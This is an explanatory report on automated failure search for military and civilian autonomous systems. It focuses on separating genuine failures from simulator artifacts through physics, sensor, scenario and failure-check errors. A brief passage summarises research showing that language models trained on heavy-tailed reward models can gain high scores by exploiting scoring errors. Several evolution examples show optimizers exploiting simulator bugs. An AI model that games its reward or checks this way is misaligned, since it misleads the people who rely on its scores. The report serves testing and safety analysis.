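# Distinguishing Genuine Failures from Simulator Artifacts in Automated Failure Search

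## How automated failure search works and what counts as an artifact

Automated failure search tests autonomous systems in simulation. An optimizing program varies the simulated situation, measures how close the system came to failing, and keeps adjusting the situation until the system fails. Testers of military drones, ground vehicles and vessels can use it much as engineers use it on cars and aircraft. Some of the failures it finds are artifacts, caused by faulty physics in the simulator, a situation that could never arise, or a bad rule for deciding what counts as failing. Most published measurements concern civilian cars, aircraft, robots and ships, so applying them to military systems usually requires inference.

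Defence testers rely on simulation because live trials cover so few of the situations that matter. Some are too dangerous to stage. A day on a test range is expensive, and the vehicle may be lost. An adversary's jammer or missile boat is seldom available to test against, and the worst failures may be so rare that no affordable number of trials would produce one. The US Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD (2024), directs test organisations to use simulation to explore failure states safely and to cover infrequent and dangerous conditions.

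Failures can also be rare in simulation. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) presents a toy runway problem in which the chance of failure per run is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Random sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to find one failure. Automated search instead concentrates its runs where failure appears close.

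### One pass through the loop

The system under test is the autonomy software, which perceives, decides and controls. Everything around it is test equipment. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop for civilian self-driving software. In one simple scenario, a car drives down a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers define each version: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off.

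The scenario generator proposes starting conditions, disturbances and the behaviour of other actors. It begins with 20 versions spread over the allowed ranges. The simulator runs the autonomy through each one and records a trace, from which the test software computes a score and a label. The score is a continuous measure of how close the run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. The label is the output of the failure check (software testers call it an oracle), the rule that decides whether the run broke a safety requirement. The optimizer then produces the next batch by picking the more dangerous versions as parents, mixing their numbers in pairs and slightly changing some of the results at random. The loop repeats until the time budget, three hours in this case, runs out. The search outputs every run labelled as failed.

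A wrong score sends the search to the wrong place, while a wrong label puts a harmless run on the list of failures or leaves a real failure off. Suppose the failure check counts only contact. A car that stops 30 centimetres short of the pedestrian passes, but its score marks the scene as promising, and later batches cluster around it. Sorokin and colleagues worry about both kinds of labelling error when they pair a fast, crude simulator with a slow, detailed one. The crude simulator sometimes shows a failure that the detailed one does not, which wastes search effort, and sometimes misses a failure that the detailed one shows, which they consider worse. They judge both errors against the detailed simulator rather than real driving.

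Test runs can have labels other than pass and fail. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested how a real small-drone system changes flight modes. They added the label "invalid" for runs in which the intended test condition never arose. For example, if the plan calls for a human to take over while the drone hovers, but the drone never hovers, the run doesn't show whether the system would pass or fail that test.

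### Adaptive stress testing

In many settings, a search can always find a failure by making the surroundings bad enough. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the driver's path at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, and finding it doesn't teach us much. Their method, adaptive stress testing (AST), therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

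A disturbance $x_t$ is anything random in the environment at time step $t$: a gust, a sensor error, another pilot's turn. A probability model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ gives the likelihood of each disturbance when the simulation is in state $s_t$. With $E$ as the set of failure states, the search tries to solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

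Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning for this problem, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Each step earns $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, so less probable disturbances earn less reward. A run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty $-d$, where $d$ is the miss distance, such as the closest approach between two aircraft. A run that ends in failure avoids the penalty and earns a fixed bonus, which may be zero. The sum of the logs equals the log of the product of the step probabilities, so among failures the most probable path earns the highest reward.

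For example, suppose two three-step paths both end in a collision. The first requires three disturbances with probability 0.5 each, for a total log-probability of −2.1. The second requires two disturbances with probability 0.9 each and one with probability 0.001, for a total of −7.1. AST ranks the first path higher because it avoids the very unlikely disturbance.

Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that issues climb and descend instructions to pilots. The search chose how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction, and a statistical model built from US radar data supplied the likelihoods. A failure was a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. For the other 82,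 nobody can tell whether a failure was unreachable or the search missed it. The results went into the certification case for ACAS X, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), an earlier version of the paper.

The 18 per cent measures how often the search found failures, not how often they would occur in operation, since Lee and colleagues drew starting positions likely to lead to trouble. The rate also varies widely with the setup. On the small-drone version of the same system, Lipkis and Agogino report that their trained adversary produced a failure 97 per cent of the time. The "most likely" failure is the most likely one under the disturbance model, so if that model misrepresents how pilots, skippers or enemies behave, the ranking of failures is wrong too.

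### An invented vessel

In an invented example, a navy is testing a 12-metre uncrewed surface vessel that navigates by radar and cameras and has to cross a busy coastal channel without hitting anything. The failure search controls the starting positions, speeds and turns of three other boats, along with wave height, visibility and radar noise. The score is the vessel's closest approach to any other boat. The failure check records a collision whenever two simplified hull outlines overlap. The navy has compared the simulator with live trials in daylight, in waves of up to one metre and at speeds of up to 20 knots, and found it adequate there. Those conditions are the simulator's validated envelope.

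After a weekend of computing, the search returns 200 candidate collisions. Each is a candidate failure, meaning a run that the failure check labelled as failed but whose cause nobody has established yet. Some may be repeats of the same problem, since a search that has found one weakness tends to find it again.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a search to steer two simulated ships into the path of a third, and it caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic cases. The third ship's collision avoidance was deliberately simple. It cut the throttle to half, turned a fixed angle to starboard and dealt with one threat at a time, so this result does not carry over to a serious system. When the researchers substituted a version that turned to port, the same trained search caused collisions in only 19 cases.

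Sensor models can also be rough. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) imitates a ship's radar with an adapted laser-scanner model and a maximum range of 5 kilometres, although the radar unit it copies reaches 69 nautical miles. Whether that matters depends on the question being studied. Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the aspects of reality relevant to that question, not how lifelike it looks. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of defences against disguised uncrewed vessels, ties a simulation's credibility to the decision it supports. It used ships' transponder reports in place of radar tracks, and describes this as good enough for comparing speed checks and choosing what to test at higher fidelity, but not for estimating the chance of detecting a real attack.

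### Genuine failures and simulator artifacts

A candidate among the 200 is a genuine failure if the autonomy would also fail in the real conditions that the simulated scenario represents, with the same boats, sea and sensors. It is a simulator artifact if the autonomy would not fail there and an error in the simulator, scenario generator, failure check or test software produced the apparent failure. Sitorus and colleagues, following a standard reliability text, define a failure as the event in which an item stops performing a required function. A collision in a log file is sometimes only weak evidence of such an event.

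*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear artifact from civilian robotics. A simulated robot places a can in a basket and lets go. Within a single step of the physics calculation, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, with no part of the robot touching it. The can flies out, and the benchmark counts this as a failure of the robot's control software.

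A simulator error during a run does not by itself make the failure an artifact, however, because the run might have failed without it. One model failed the can task 23 times, and 21 of those failures contained this kind of ejection. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the recorded actions with the ejection suppressed, 18 of the 21 runs succeeded. The other three still failed, so the ejection alone did not determine their outcome. Some successful runs also contained ejections, because an ejected can may land back in the basket. Even the suppressed runs show only what would happen in a better simulator, which may differ from what would happen on a real robot.

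The repeats in that experiment relied on exact replay, which means running a recorded candidate again so that every state matches the recording. A controlled rerun is a replay in which the tester changes one thing to see whether the failure depends on it. AST makes replay fairly easy because the search can store and reuse the random seeds (the numbers that fix the simulator's random draws). Replay is harder in other setups, where a failure can be flaky, meaning that it appears in only some repeats of the same scenario.

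Artifacts can outnumber genuine failures. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, sorted 1,219 events from a civilian traffic simulator into 690 artifacts, 230 valid failures and 299 dangerous events without a confirmed failure. The totals are consistent with every collision being valid and every artifact being an episode of hard braking, so the 57 per cent artifact share may mostly reflect how that simulator handles emergency stops. It is not a forecast of the share among the 200 vessel collisions. Optimizing search could raise or lower the share, but there is reason to expect an increase because it rewards anything that triggers the failure check.

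### Four hard cases

Suppose a bug in the vessel's simulator blanks the radar for two seconds. The autonomy deletes its track of a nearby boat, never detects the boat again, and hits it. The candidate is an artifact, because the scenario specifies clear weather and a working radar, and the real vessel would have kept the track in those conditions. But real radars also lose targets in rain or among breaking waves, and software that deletes a track after two seconds might well fail then. The testers should record the run as an artifact of the radar model and also write a new scenario with a realistic dropout to test for this weakness. The new candidate is genuine if the autonomy would fail in the real conditions that scenario represents.

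A scenario can be impossible even when its physics is correct. Lee and colleagues describe one near collision in which they could not tell how the aircraft had reached their starting positions, or whether real aircraft could. If no real condition corresponds to the scenario, the counterfactual doesn't apply, and the candidate is an artifact of the scenario generator. A rare scenario, however, can still produce a genuine failure. In other encounters, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged this even rarer than their model implied, and noted that the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive. Such a failure is genuine if a pilot could really fly that way, but its estimated likelihood needs correcting. Contrived setups can also uncover real defects. Lee and colleagues started three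 aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for its centre, and found encounters in which every aircraft received conflicting coordination messages. The ACAS X developers already knew about the flaw and were addressing it.

Behaviour that is unrealistic in merchant traffic may be realistic in military testing. Sitorus and colleagues criticise earlier ship searches in which the other vessel kept steering at the ship under test, which they call operationally unrealistic. That seems right for merchant traffic, but a hostile boat may steer that way. The navy in the invented example therefore has to state whether the other boats represent fishermen or attackers before anyone can call a scenario impossible.

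A simulator can also reproduce a real failure but get its severity wrong. Suppose the simulated hull loses speed too slowly, and a run shows the vessel hitting a fishing boat at 12 knots when the real one would have hit it at three. The failure is still genuine because both are collisions. If the real vessel would have stopped five metres short, the candidate is an artifact if the requirement only forbids contact, but still a genuine failure if it demands 50 metres of clearance. Standard AST does not distinguish degrees of failure. Once it has found one, it only looks for more likely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a variant that also rewards severity, so a severity error would affect its search as well.

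Some candidates are impossible to resolve. One of the 200 might take place at night in three-metre waves, outside the validated envelope, with no better simulator available and no safe way to stage it live. The real vessel would behave in some definite way, but the testers lack the evidence to establish how. The labelling scheme in Cui and colleagues has six categories and none for "undecided", so testers may be tempted to guess. If they make the convenient guess and call the candidate an artifact, they risk false dismissal, which means labelling a genuine failure as an artifact and closing it.

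Testers can report the number of genuine failures as a range by counting unresolved candidates separately. If they correctly confirm $g$ genuine failures and leave $u$ candidates unresolved, the true number lies between $g$ and $g + u$. Zhou and colleagues give a similar range for their robot scores. One model's reported success rate on five tasks was 83.1 per cent. The rate could range from 75.8 per cent, if every run with a suspected contact artifact counts as a failure, to 98.5 per cent, if every such run counts as a success.

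## Why optimizing search concentrates on simulator errors

The 200 collisions from the vessel's weekend search are not a random sample, because the optimizer kept the scenarios that scored as most dangerous and tried more like them. A scenario can score as dangerous because the autonomy handles it badly or because the simulator models it incorrectly, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

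### Selecting on a score that contains error

Write the score of a scenario as

$$U = V + \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is the true severity (how badly the real vessel would do in those conditions) and $\varepsilon$ is the simulator's error, positive when the simulation looks worse than reality. Suppose the errors average out to zero over all scenarios. They still don't average out among the top scorers, because a positive error pushes a scenario up the ranking and a negative one pushes it down.

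*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every individual estimate is unbiased. The paper's simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 such options the average rises to about 2.0, and with a million to about 4.9.

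The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original figures were too low because of an error in the simulation model. So if scenarios differ in true severity by much more than the simulator's typical error, the top of the list will mostly be dangerous scenarios.

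Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same bias for physics simulators. They trained controllers for two small balancing machines on a set of $n$ simulators with randomly varied physical parameters. Let $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ be the average score of controller $\theta$ on those $n$ simulators and $J(\theta)$ its average over all the simulators they might have drawn. Then

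$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0.$$

For any controller fixed in advance, $\hat{J}_n$ is right on average. But the optimizer picks the controller that scores best on the $n$ simulators, so that controller's score is at least as high as the truly best controller's score on them and, on average, overstates its real performance. Failure search maximizes danger instead of performance, so it overstates danger. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows, which is an argument for scoring each scenario on several varied simulators. That wouldn't remove a flaw they all share, because the proof rests on the assumption that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulators.

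Search can exploit errors even in an accurate simulator. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about decision rules built on predictive models, where optimization can exploit the errors that remain in even a highly accurate model. The size of the effect varies a good deal. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports tests of rules for allocating a limited number of treatments, each evaluated on the same data that produced it. The evaluations overstated the true value by 6.9 per cent on one dataset and 23.6 per cent on a synthetic one, but slightly understated it on two others.

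The effect of stricter selection depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed the same sum of true value and error for reward models, the learned scoring functions that developers use to train language models. They assumed that the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, so very large errors are much more common than equally large true values. They proved that, under these assumptions, the average true value of the highest-scoring cases approaches that of ordinary cases as selection gets stricter. If the error's tail is thin enough and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps raising the average true value. The reward models they examined looked thin-tailed.

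Physics simulators' errors are plausibly heavy-tailed. They tend to be small but are occasionally enormous, as when the can in Zhou and colleagues' experiment shot off at 22 metres per second. The vessel's score can't go below a gap of zero metres, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but the mechanism does. Suppose the simulator is accurate to within a metre in nearly every run, but displaces a boat by 100 metres in one run in 10,000. If real collisions are about as rare, many of the zero-metre gaps will come from displaced boats in scenes without a real collision.

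Kwa and colleagues add that independence probably fails in practice, and it certainly fails here. Simulated hulls touch only in dangerous runs, so an error in the contact calculation can appear only in those runs. Searching for dangerous runs therefore also leads toward the runs where that error can appear.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate back towards the average in proportion to how unreliable it is. With normally distributed values and errors, the expected true value is

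$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(U - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all scenarios and $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the standard deviations of true severity and simulator error. The formula works equally well for distances. Suppose real closest approaches average 100 metres with a standard deviation of 30. A simulated gap of 2 metres in daylight and calm water, where the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 5 metres, implies an expected real gap of about 5 metres. The same 2 metres at night in heavy seas, with an error of 40 metres, implies about 65.

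The correction changes the ranking only because the error differs between the two conditions. A uniform error would shrink every score by the same factor. But the 40 metres is a guess, since the navy has no live data from heavy seas at night. Discounting those scenarios also steers the search away from conditions in which the real vessel may be weak.

### How many of the 200 are genuine

The failure check turns scores into labels, so the tester can count scenarios instead of metres. Let $g$ be the fraction of randomly sampled scenarios that contain a genuine failure and $s$ the fraction that contain an artifact. Let $a$ be the number of times more often the search runs a genuine-failure scenario than random sampling would, and $b$ the same factor for artifact scenarios. In $N$ runs the search then collects $Nga$ genuine failures and $Nsb$ artifacts, so

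$$\text{genuine share} = \frac{g\,a}{g\,a + s\,b}.$$

For the vessel, suppose that genuine failures and artifacts each occur in 1 of every 10,000 random scenarios, and that the search makes genuine failures 100 times as frequent and artifacts 900 times as frequent. Then $ga = 0.01$ and $sb = 0.09$, so the genuine share is 10 per cent, or 20 of the 200 candidates. Under random sampling, both factors equal 1 and the share is 50 per cent. All four inputs are invented, and finding the real share requires examining the candidates, for example by replaying them in another simulator.

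The first two rows of the table restate these two cases, and each of the last two changes one input of the failure search.

| Case | $g$ | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ | Genuine share | Genuine among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| Failure search | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 20 |
| Search, autonomy fails a tenth as often | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 900 | 1% | 2 |
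| Search, simulator errs a tenth as often | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 900 | 53% | 105 |

The third row shows a problem for anyone testing a mature system. As developers fix the autonomy, $g$ falls while $s$ stays the same, so the same search on the same simulator returns almost entirely artifacts. A tester who has reviewed 198 artifacts may well assume that the two genuine failures are artifacts too.

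Search is still a better way to find genuine failures than random sampling, even though only 10 per cent of its candidates are genuine. One search run in ten produces a candidate, so collecting 200 takes about 2,000 runs, while random sampling would need a million. In 2,000 runs, a tester should expect 20 genuine failures from the search and 0.2 from random sampling, although the search also leaves more candidates to sort. *Adaptive Stress Testing* makes a similar comparison for aircraft collision avoidance, giving both methods equal computing time on a laptop. As that time increased, the search found near collisions in more of the 100 encounters, while random sampling found none at any of the times tried.

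There are reasons to expect $b$ to be larger than $a$. Developers have usually found and fixed the easy genuine failures before an automated search begins, but they may not have done the same for simulator errors in unusual scenarios. Optimizers also push towards extremes of speed, closeness and timing, where the physics approximations are least accurate. However, an optimizer can only home in on a failure if scores improve gradually on the way to it. If the simulator's error grows gradually as boats get closer, the score leads the search straight to it. An isolated glitch, such as a crash in the radar code at one exact bearing, doesn't affect the scores of neighbouring scenarios, so the search will hit it about as often as random sampling does. For glitches like that $b$ stays near 1, and a genuine weakness with gradually improving scores around it would dominate the list.

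The formula counts runs, and many runs can share one cause. All 180 artifacts could come from a single simulator bug that the search found repeatedly, in which case one repair would clear most of the navy's list. The 20 genuine failures could also come from a single weakness in the autonomy.

### Why the likelihood term does not remove solver errors

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, and at first sight this should keep artifacts out. A boat that jumps 100 metres is absurd, and the method penalizes improbable events. But it only penalizes improbable disturbances. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* the next state of the environment is a function of the current state $z_t$, the autonomy's action $u_t$ and the disturbance $x_t$:

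$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, u_t, x_t).$$

The likelihood term in the reward, $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, covers only the disturbance $x_t$. A solver error, meaning a mistake in the program that calculates motion, occurs inside $f$. The disturbance model does not assign it a probability, so triggering it adds no penalty beyond the one for the disturbances that lead up to it.

In one of the vessel's collisions, a fishing boat makes two sharp turns at exactly the wrong moments, for a total log-probability of −12. In another, all three boats hold steady courses in ordinary waves, but the solver misplaces one of them, and the total is −3. The search ranks the second collision as $e^{9}$, or about 8,000, times more probable. To correct this, a tester would have to multiply each path's probability by the chance that the real vessel would also fail on it. If that chance is 0.9 for the first collision and 1 in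 100,000 for the second, the order reverses. But the tester won't know those chances until someone has investigated the candidates.

The search can also disguise an artifact as an everyday failure of the autonomous system. Once Lee and colleagues' method has found a failure, it searches only for more likely ones. If that failure is an artifact, the optimizer uses the rest of its budget to remove unusual disturbances from the run. The tester then sees the artifact near the top of the list, in a run with calm weather and orderly traffic.

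Lee and colleagues' own aircraft simulator gives a small example of an error that the disturbance probabilities don't reflect. It moved the aircraft forward in one-second steps by forward Euler integration, which uses the speed at the start of each step for the whole step. If it was applied to altitude, this method would leave an aircraft that pulls up from level flight into a climb of 1,500 feet per minute about 12 feet too low. The vertical threshold for a near collision was 100 feet, so an error of that size could change the outcome only in borderline cases. Lee and colleagues attribute the near collisions they describe to manoeuvres, coordination and pilot delay.

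The likelihood term helps with some artifacts. If the contact calculation breaks only when a fishing boat does 90 knots, a sensible disturbance model gives that speed a very low probability, so the search will rank that failure below more likely ones. The term does not filter out artifacts that ordinary conditions can trigger.

Kwa and colleagues prove a related result about a penalty that developers use to keep a language model close to its usual behaviour during training. With a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small penalty by producing an extreme-scoring output on rare occasions. The parallel is loose, because their penalty applies to a whole distribution of outputs, while adaptive stress testing penalizes each path separately. In both settings, a penalty for unusual behaviour does not prevent optimization from exploiting a scoring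 error that can be reached with little penalty.

### Precedents in model checking and digital evolution

Engineers who verify hardware designs have dealt with false failures for decades. A model checker is a program that explores every state a design can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement. Industrial designs have too many states for this, so engineers merge similar states into a smaller abstract model. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) shows how merging can produce a false failure, using a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The requirement is that the light always returns to red eventually. Merging green and yellow into a single state, "go", gives the model a behaviour that the real light lacks. Since green leads to yellow, "go" can now lead to itself, so the model can stay there for ever. The checker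 then reports a violation, which the paper calls a spurious counterexample.

Their method tests every counterexample against the original design. If the design can follow the reported path, the engineers have found a bug. If it can't, the program finds the first point where the path departs from anything the design could do, splits the merged state there, and runs the check again. On a Fujitsu design with about 10,000 lines of code, which two existing checkers could not handle, the method found a subtle error after three rounds of refinement.

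Clarke and colleagues' setting has two features that failure search lacks. First, they have the original design as a formal object, so a program can decide whether a counterexample is spurious, whereas the vessel's testers have to run a trial at sea to check a simulated collision. Second, their abstract model contains every behaviour of the original and some extra ones, so if the abstract model passes, the design does too. A physics simulator adds some behaviours and omits others, so it can produce false failures, and a pass in simulation does not guarantee that the real system passes.

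Digital evolution works more like failure search. Researchers generate many simulated creatures or designs, score them, and breed variations of the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from people who ran such experiments, and several concern physics errors. When Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to swim, his simulator used simple Euler integration, which was adequate for ordinary movement but accumulated errors during fast movement. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and shot through the water. In a later project, Nick Cheney and colleagues bred soft robots in a simulator that took coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Selection produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed those cells back out, which made the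 robots vibrate across the floor.

In another account, Robert Feldt was evolving control software in 1997 for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search and became suspicious when near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions produced a braking force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

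In all of these experiments the researchers wanted good performance, and simulator errors produced false successes. A failure search looks for bad performance instead, so the same kind of error produces false failures. We can't tell from these accounts how often searches exploit simulator errors, because Lehman and colleagues chose them as highlights from 90 submissions. But fixing one bug may not be enough. William Punch's team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got a solution with all the atoms at a single point. The physicists on the project patched their energy model, and the next search returned a solution that violated a different physical law.

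### Searching for simulator errors on purpose

Artifacts are a nuisance only when the goal is to learn about the autonomous system. Lehman and colleagues classify the stories about Sims, Cheney and Feldt as "unintended debugging", and point out that each exploit exposed a fault that would otherwise have stayed in the simulator. Feldt's experience contributed to early work on using evolutionary search to test software.

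Some teams now search for simulator errors deliberately. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) tested four physics engines, one each from Google, NVIDIA, Taichi Graphics and Stanford. To check only the engine, it used a principle from physics. In a deterministic, non-chaotic system without friction, two different starting states under the same forces can't end in the same final state. The program nudges a starting state, then adjusts the nudge to bring the two final states together. If the final states match while the starting states still differ, the engine has made a mistake. The program also uses past results to pick starting states more likely to reveal errors, so this is an optimizing search with the simulator as its target. Over about 20 days, with 10,000 inputs for each of eight combinations of engine and scene, it found 5,932 inputs that produced wrong results, roughly 7 per cent. Many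 of these inputs may share a cause, and the check doesn't cover systems with friction.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes a method that searches for simulator errors and corrects them. A learned model called a critic detects where a simulator disagrees with the true system, and training then concentrates on those places. In one demonstration, an agent had to get through a small gap in a wall, where the winds were complicated. The first version of the simulator, trained on data from random movement, was wrong in the gap. The critic identified the error, and further rounds of training brought the simulated winds close to the true ones. Such comparisons need data from the true system, which the navy lacks for heavy seas at night.

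The defence example comes from OptTek, which sells the search software. Its *Stress Testing to Harden Simulation Models and Uncover "Brittle" Behavior* describes a search on a model of an interceptor, a missile that shoots down other missiles or aircraft. The optimizer looked for the largest miss distance in a region where the interceptor should usually hit. The search exposed discontinuous behaviour that no physical missile could show, and the developers changed the model's logic. OptTek doesn't name the programme or say how many errors the search found or how long it took. *Optimization and Analysis for Defense Simulation Models*, by two OptTek officers (Ramirez and Thengvall, 2024), says only in general terms that such tools can help to verify and validate models, and doesn't mention the interceptor. The account is plausible, given the Feldt case, but it relies on the vendor's own report.

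In the interceptor search, a large miss in an easy region could equally have meant that the interceptor's guidance was poor. OptTek's developers were checking the model, so they looked for a modelling fault and found one. A team using the same search and score to test the guidance software would have had to determine whether the guidance or the model caused the miss. Xiao and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their check tests the engine against a physical law and involves no autonomy.

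The vessel's testers could run that kind of check before the weekend search begins. If the repairs cut the artifact rate to a tenth of its current level, the share of failures that are genuine would rise from 10 to 53 per cent, as long as the optimizer doesn't find the remaining errors more easily than the old ones.

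## Where artifacts arise: physics, sensors, scenarios and failure checks

Before the vessel's testers can repair an artifact, they have to find the part of the test setup that produced it. *DriveFuzz* (2022) searched for failures in two civilian driving systems running inside CARLA, a driving simulator, and traced what it found to 34 separate faults, 31 in the driving software and three in CARLA. CARLA's share, 9 per cent, is much lower than the 57 per cent artifact share in Cui and colleagues' traffic simulator, but their figure counts events rather than the faults that cause them.

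*DriveFuzz* reports diagnosing each failure by replaying the recorded messages to check whether the sensors read the surroundings accurately, the perception software interpreted the readings correctly, the planner found a feasible path, and the controller sent suitable commands. If all four worked and the vehicle still crashed, the simulator is the most likely cause. The logs don't always give clear answers, because most artifacts resemble failures that could really happen.

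| Source | Error | Trace in the logs | Real failure it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Bad contact calculation | Speed jumps within one time step | Hard impact |
| Physics | Time step too long | Often none in any single step | Weak grip, slow drift |
| Physics | Lookup table used beyond its data | Inputs outside the table's range | Misjudged stopping distance |
| Sensors | Unrealistic images or echoes | Missed detections even in easy scenes | Poor perception |
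| Scenario generator | Actors created inside each other | Overlap at time zero | Sudden collision |
| Scenario generator | Wrong map or chart | Planned route runs through an object | Outdated chart |
| Failure check | Wrong shapes or distances | Collision label, but no change in motion | Glancing contact |
| Test software | Lost or ignored command | Command without a response | Steering fault |
| Test software | Clocks out of step | Simulated and real time drift apart | Slow reactions |

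### Physics: contact, time steps and lookup tables

Simulated objects move in small steps, so two solid bodies can end a step slightly overlapping. The physics engine, the program that calculates motion, then has to push them apart. PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, does this within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. MuJoCo, which is popular in robotics, spreads the correction over several steps. Zhou and colleagues compared the two by placing their can in its basket at 300 positions, with no robot present. PhysX threw the can out of position in 91 per cent of them, and MuJoCo in 5 per cent with its default settings. When they made MuJoCo's correction faster, its figure rose to 42 per cent. (The ejections in their benchmark began with overlaps that PhysX had reported by mistake.)

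A simple calculation can expose this kind of error. Suppose the log shows a 10-tonne vessel speeding up by 10 metres per second within a step of 10 milliseconds. That takes a force of 10 million newtons, about the weight of 1,000 tonnes, which would wreck a small boat in a real harbour. Contact errors can also make objects stick together. In one robot benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found objects that stayed stuck to an open gripper. This error causes no jump in speed, and the log looks much like that of a robot that has failed to let go.

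Errors from an overlong time step are harder to spot. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov simulated the same robot hand in four engines. The hand gripped a capsule while the arm swung about, and they lengthened the time step until it dropped the capsule. The longest step at which it held on was 16 ms in MuJoCo, 2 ms in PhysX, 1/4 ms in ODE and 1/32 ms in Bullet. They had developed MuJoCo, and all four engines have changed since, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. But the hand kept hold of the capsule in every engine when the steps were short enough. With longer steps, in their words, the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model", in which the hand can't grip.

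A tester who saw only the long-step run would blame the grip. The capsule might slide out gradually, with nothing odd in any single step. Physics engines built for games can make such errors harder to notice, because they often add artificial damping to keep the motion stable. The motion can then look smooth and still be wrong, without the visible instability that would alert a tester.

Search encourages the use of long time steps because doubling the step roughly halves the computing time. Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*, surveyed 82 robotics developers, several of whom wanted simulations that run faster than real time. One had found this hard to do without making the physics engine unstable. Erez and colleagues describe similar trouble in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which used a real-time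 simulation of the humanoid robot Atlas. The simulation was "borderline usable" for at least six months of the nine-month programme, and grasping with a complex hand stayed difficult for even longer.

Lookup tables cause a different kind of error when a simulator needs a value beyond their last entry. A simulator often takes a quantity such as water drag from a table of values measured at set speeds. Above the highest speed in the table, it either repeats the last entry or extends the line through the last two. Suppose a vessel's true drag grows with the square of its speed and the table stops at 20 knots. At 30 knots the true drag is 2.25 times the last entry. Repeating that entry makes the drag 56 per cent too low, and extending the line through the entries at 15 and 20 knots makes it 17 per cent too low. With too little drag, the simulated vessel takes too long to slow down, so a search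 that raises its speed will find collisions that look like a real misjudgement of stopping distance.

The problem is visible in a log that records the table's inputs as well as its outputs. A drag figure that stays constant while the speed changes is a strong clue. One of Afzal and colleagues' respondents described a similar mistake with a wheeled vehicle. The model had no tyres, so it no longer cornered or braked realistically at higher speeds.

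### Engines that disagree on the same scene

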